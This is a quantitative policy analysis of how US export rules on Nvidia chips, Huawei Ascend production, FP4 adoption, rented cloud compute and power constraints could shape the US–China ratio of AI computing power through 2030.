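Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough processor dies for 1.2 million Huawei Ascend chips in 2027 in the worst case. It could make enough for more than 6 million if half of the dies worked and Huawei's AI chips got half of China's advanced capacity. The worst case looks too low, since Epoch AI already puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million. Six million chips as fast as the 2026 average would equal about 3.5 million H100s. If US additions also grew 2.5-fold, to about 63 million H100-equivalents, those chips would give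 a d of only 0.056, though faster Ascend designs would raise it.

High-bandwidth memory probably limits Huawei's production of Ascend chips more than the supply of dies does. SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would increase its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 of these to make millions of Ascend dies a month. The Chinese memory maker CXMT aimed to mass-produce a generation of high-bandwidth memory called HBM3 in 2026, but Rhodium Group calls its ability to deliver unproven.

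Rhodium's projections for 2030 imply a wide range for d. On the strict path, the United States has 12 units of computing power in 2027 for every 1 China has. If the US stock then doubles every year, it reaches 96 units in 2030, an increase of 84. If Chinese production is weak, the 2030 ratio of 17 means China has 5.6 units, an increase of 4.6, so d is about 0.055. If production is strong, China has 19.2 units, an increase of 18.2, and d is about 0.22. Other plausible growth rates for the US stock hardly change either value of d.

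The next table repeats the model with d = 0.2.

| Rule in 2030 | Ratio if m = 0.05 | Ratio if m = 0.1 | Ratio if m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imports | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Limit frozen at the H200 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Moving limit | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Cut-down version of the newest chip | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

The export rule now makes a difference of at most about 2 points, down from as much as 15. US controls on chipmaking equipment would then matter more than controls on chips. Foreign suppliers still have about three-quarters of China's market for that equipment. The MATCH Act, one of the bills Congress is considering for the defence package, would press allied countries to stop servicing the restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Rhodium Group expects the machines would degrade and eventually fail without servicing.

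With m at 0.2 and k at 1.5, imports add 0.13 to China's total. Even if selling chips to China holds Huawei back, as some argue, the US lead would shrink unless sales reduced Chinese production by at least 0.13. That would be a two-thirds cut if d would otherwise be 0.2, and impossible if d would otherwise be 0.05, because imports would then add more than China's whole industry makes. Sales could still benefit the United States after 2030 if they permanently held back Chinese chipmaking, but in 2030 itself they would almost certainly narrow the lead.

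### Volume against delay

For a given level of Chinese production, lower volume and longer delay can substitute for each other. At 40 per cent growth a year, frontier performance per dollar doubles in about two years, so two more years of delay would halve the computing power China buys, as would halving its spending. The table applies this to rules that let a chip go to China a fixed number of years after its American release, with d reset to 0.05.

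| Delay | k | Ratio if m = 0.05 | Ratio if m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 12 | 5.2 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 13 | 6.6 |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 15 | 8.1 |
| 4 years | 3.8 | 16 | 9.8 |

The United States stays further ahead with a one-year delay at the low volume than with a four-year delay at the high volume. Officials therefore have less reason to worry about which generation they approve if they can enforce a cap on volume, but the delay has to be long if they cannot.

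Trump's timetable would delay the B300 by three and a half to four and a half years. At the high volume, that gives a ratio of 9 to 11, close to the 12 under the frozen limit. Jensen Huang's principle that Nvidia should be free to sell older generations gives a ratio of about 5 if "older generations" means the one Nvidia has just replaced. Trump's timetable would therefore leave the United States with about twice the lead that Huang's principle would, though the two proposals sound alike.

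Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest aiming for a US lead of 8 or 9 to 1 in total computing power. In the model, with d at 0.05 and k at 1.5, Washington would have to hold China's import spending to between 9 and 11 per cent of American spending to keep each year's additions at that ratio. Representative John Moolenaar's minimum of 10 to 1 would allow 7.5 per cent. If China's own output reached a tenth of US additions, his minimum would allow no imports. The January 2026 volume cap, set at half of American sales of each approved chip, is much looser than any of these limits.

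### FP4 and memory

The starting value of 1.5 for k assumes that developers train in FP8. If they did most of the arithmetic in FP4, which Hopper chips don't support, k would rise to about 2.5. Training entirely in FP4 would raise it to 5, according to IFP's figure.

| Use of FP4 | k in 2026 | Frozen limit: k in 2030 | Frozen limit: ratio in 2030 | Ratio in 2030 if k stays at its 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
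| None | 1.5 | 5.8 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Most training arithmetic | 2.5 | 9.6 | 14 | 7.7 |
| All training | 5 | 19 | 17 | 11 |

The table keeps m at 0.2 and d at 0.05, although d would also fall if American companies used FP4 and most Chinese chips could not use it. The table uses the 40 per cent growth rate because Epoch AI's 49 per cent already includes gains from shorter number formats, so using it would count FP4 twice.

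The last column applies to a moving limit only if the exportable chip still lacks the format that American developers use. Blackwell supports FP4, so the penalty for lacking it would disappear once the limit reached Blackwell. The step from Hopper to Blackwell would therefore help China more than an ordinary one-generation step. A later step would help China as much only if Nvidia introduced another format that developers widely adopted.

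A frozen limit does much less to restrict inference that depends on memory speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. After accounting for rising prices, bandwidth per dollar grew by about 7 per cent a year. At 2025 rental prices the H200 offered slightly more bandwidth per dollar than the B300, so k for this kind of inference began at about 0.9. Four years of growth at 7 per cent would raise it only to 1.2. With m at 0.2, the ratio would then be about 4.6, even with the limit frozen at the H200.

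That estimate is probably too favourable to the old chip. The trend covers about two decades, and bandwidth has lately risen faster than that. The estimate also ignores networking costs and the H200's disadvantage in fast services. But an old chip clearly keeps its value much longer for slow, bulk inference than for training.

### Chips in place by 2030

After a rule change, the ratio of all chips in place changes more slowly than the ratio of chips added in a year, because it also includes every chip from earlier years.

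Suppose that at the end of 2026 the United States has 40 million H100-equivalents and China has 4 million. The United States adds another 40 million in 2027, and its annual additions grow by 50 per cent a year after that. China adds 5 per cent of the US amount each year until the limit moves and 18.3 per cent from then on, which is the moving-limit case with m at 0.2.

| When the limit moves | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
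|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never, and no imports | 13 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Start of 2028 | 13 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Start of 2029 | 13 | 16 | 9.0 | 7.3 |

In the year the limit moves, the ratio of chips added drops from 20 to 5.5. If that happens in 2029, the ratio of chips in place is still 7.3 two years later. The delay is fairly short because recent chips make up most of a fast-growing stock. If the United States instead added 40 million every year, a limit that moved in 2029 would leave a ratio of 8.8 at the end of 2030.

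A moving limit might well start in 2028 or 2029, when the ban before Congress would expire and Trump's timetable would come due. Delaying it by a year would preserve some of the US lead in 2030, but most of the drop in that lead would still happen soon after the limit began.

The example leaves out chips that owners retire. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say companies replace chips and servers every three to six years. If every chip lasted four years, the chips from 2026 or earlier would be gone by the end of 2030, and the ratio for a 2028 move would fall only from 6.3 to 6.0.

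### What could change the result

The ratios for a moving limit assume that Beijing lets the chips in. If it instead keeps m near zero, as it nearly did in 2026, and d stays at 0.05, the ratio is 20 whatever limit the US sets. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Beijing might relax its restrictions for a better chip than the H200, or keep them to protect Huawei.

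Chinese spending would also depend on the quality of the chips. If companies would spend 0.2 on chips near the frontier but only 0.05 on H200s in 2030, the ratios would be 5.5 and 17, further apart than when spending is the same under both rules. IFP assumed a smaller effect of this kind in its H200 scenarios, keeping Chinese companies' spending the same but limiting government subsidies to $15 billion because the chip was a worse bargain. Companies could instead spend more on weaker chips to get the computing power they need.

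A frozen limit might eventually amount to a ban. By 2030 the H200 would be six years old, and Nvidia would have little reason to keep making it when the same factories could make far more valuable chips. The January 2026 rule also ties exports to American sales of the same chip, which have nearly stopped. If China could no longer buy H200s, the ratio for the frozen limit would be 20 instead of 12. The ratio could instead be lower than 12 if BIS limited only TPP and let Nvidia sell a cheap new design with the H200's performance, because k would then rise much more slowly.

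Exports could also reduce what the United States adds, which the model fixes at 1. IFP found that manufacturing capacity was so scarce in 2026 that some customers were offering double the usual price to secure supply. If factories are still at full capacity in 2030 and American buyers lose three chips for every four that China gains, a moving limit with m at 0.2 gives a ratio of 4.9 instead of 5.5.

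Electricity is more likely to limit the United States than China. Rhodium Group projects that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the American figure. Huawei's main system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 rack for the same work, so 280 gigawatts of Huawei systems would do the work of about 110 gigawatts of GB200s. Rhodium assumes this efficiency gap stays roughly the same, which requires Huawei to improve as fast as Nvidia. Even so, China would run short of chips well before it ran short of power.

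American companies have to wait for grid connections and permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large US data centre takes about two years from approval to first operation, and they warn that grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints. If such delays cut US additions in 2030 by a fifth, every ratio would fall by a fifth. The ratio would then be 16 with no exports, and 4.4 with a moving limit and high Chinese spending.

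Rented chips would narrow the lead further. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. The increase of 1.8 million would be about 3 per cent of US additions in 2027 if those grew 2.5-fold. Adding the same share (0.03) to China's side in 2030 would lower the ratio from 20 to 12.5 with no imports, but only from 5.5 to 4.7 with a moving limit. The forecast came before BIS extended its controls to rented chips in November. If Washington enforces the new rule strictly, much of this growth may not happen. If it lets renting continue, an export ban would protect much less of the lead than the model implies.
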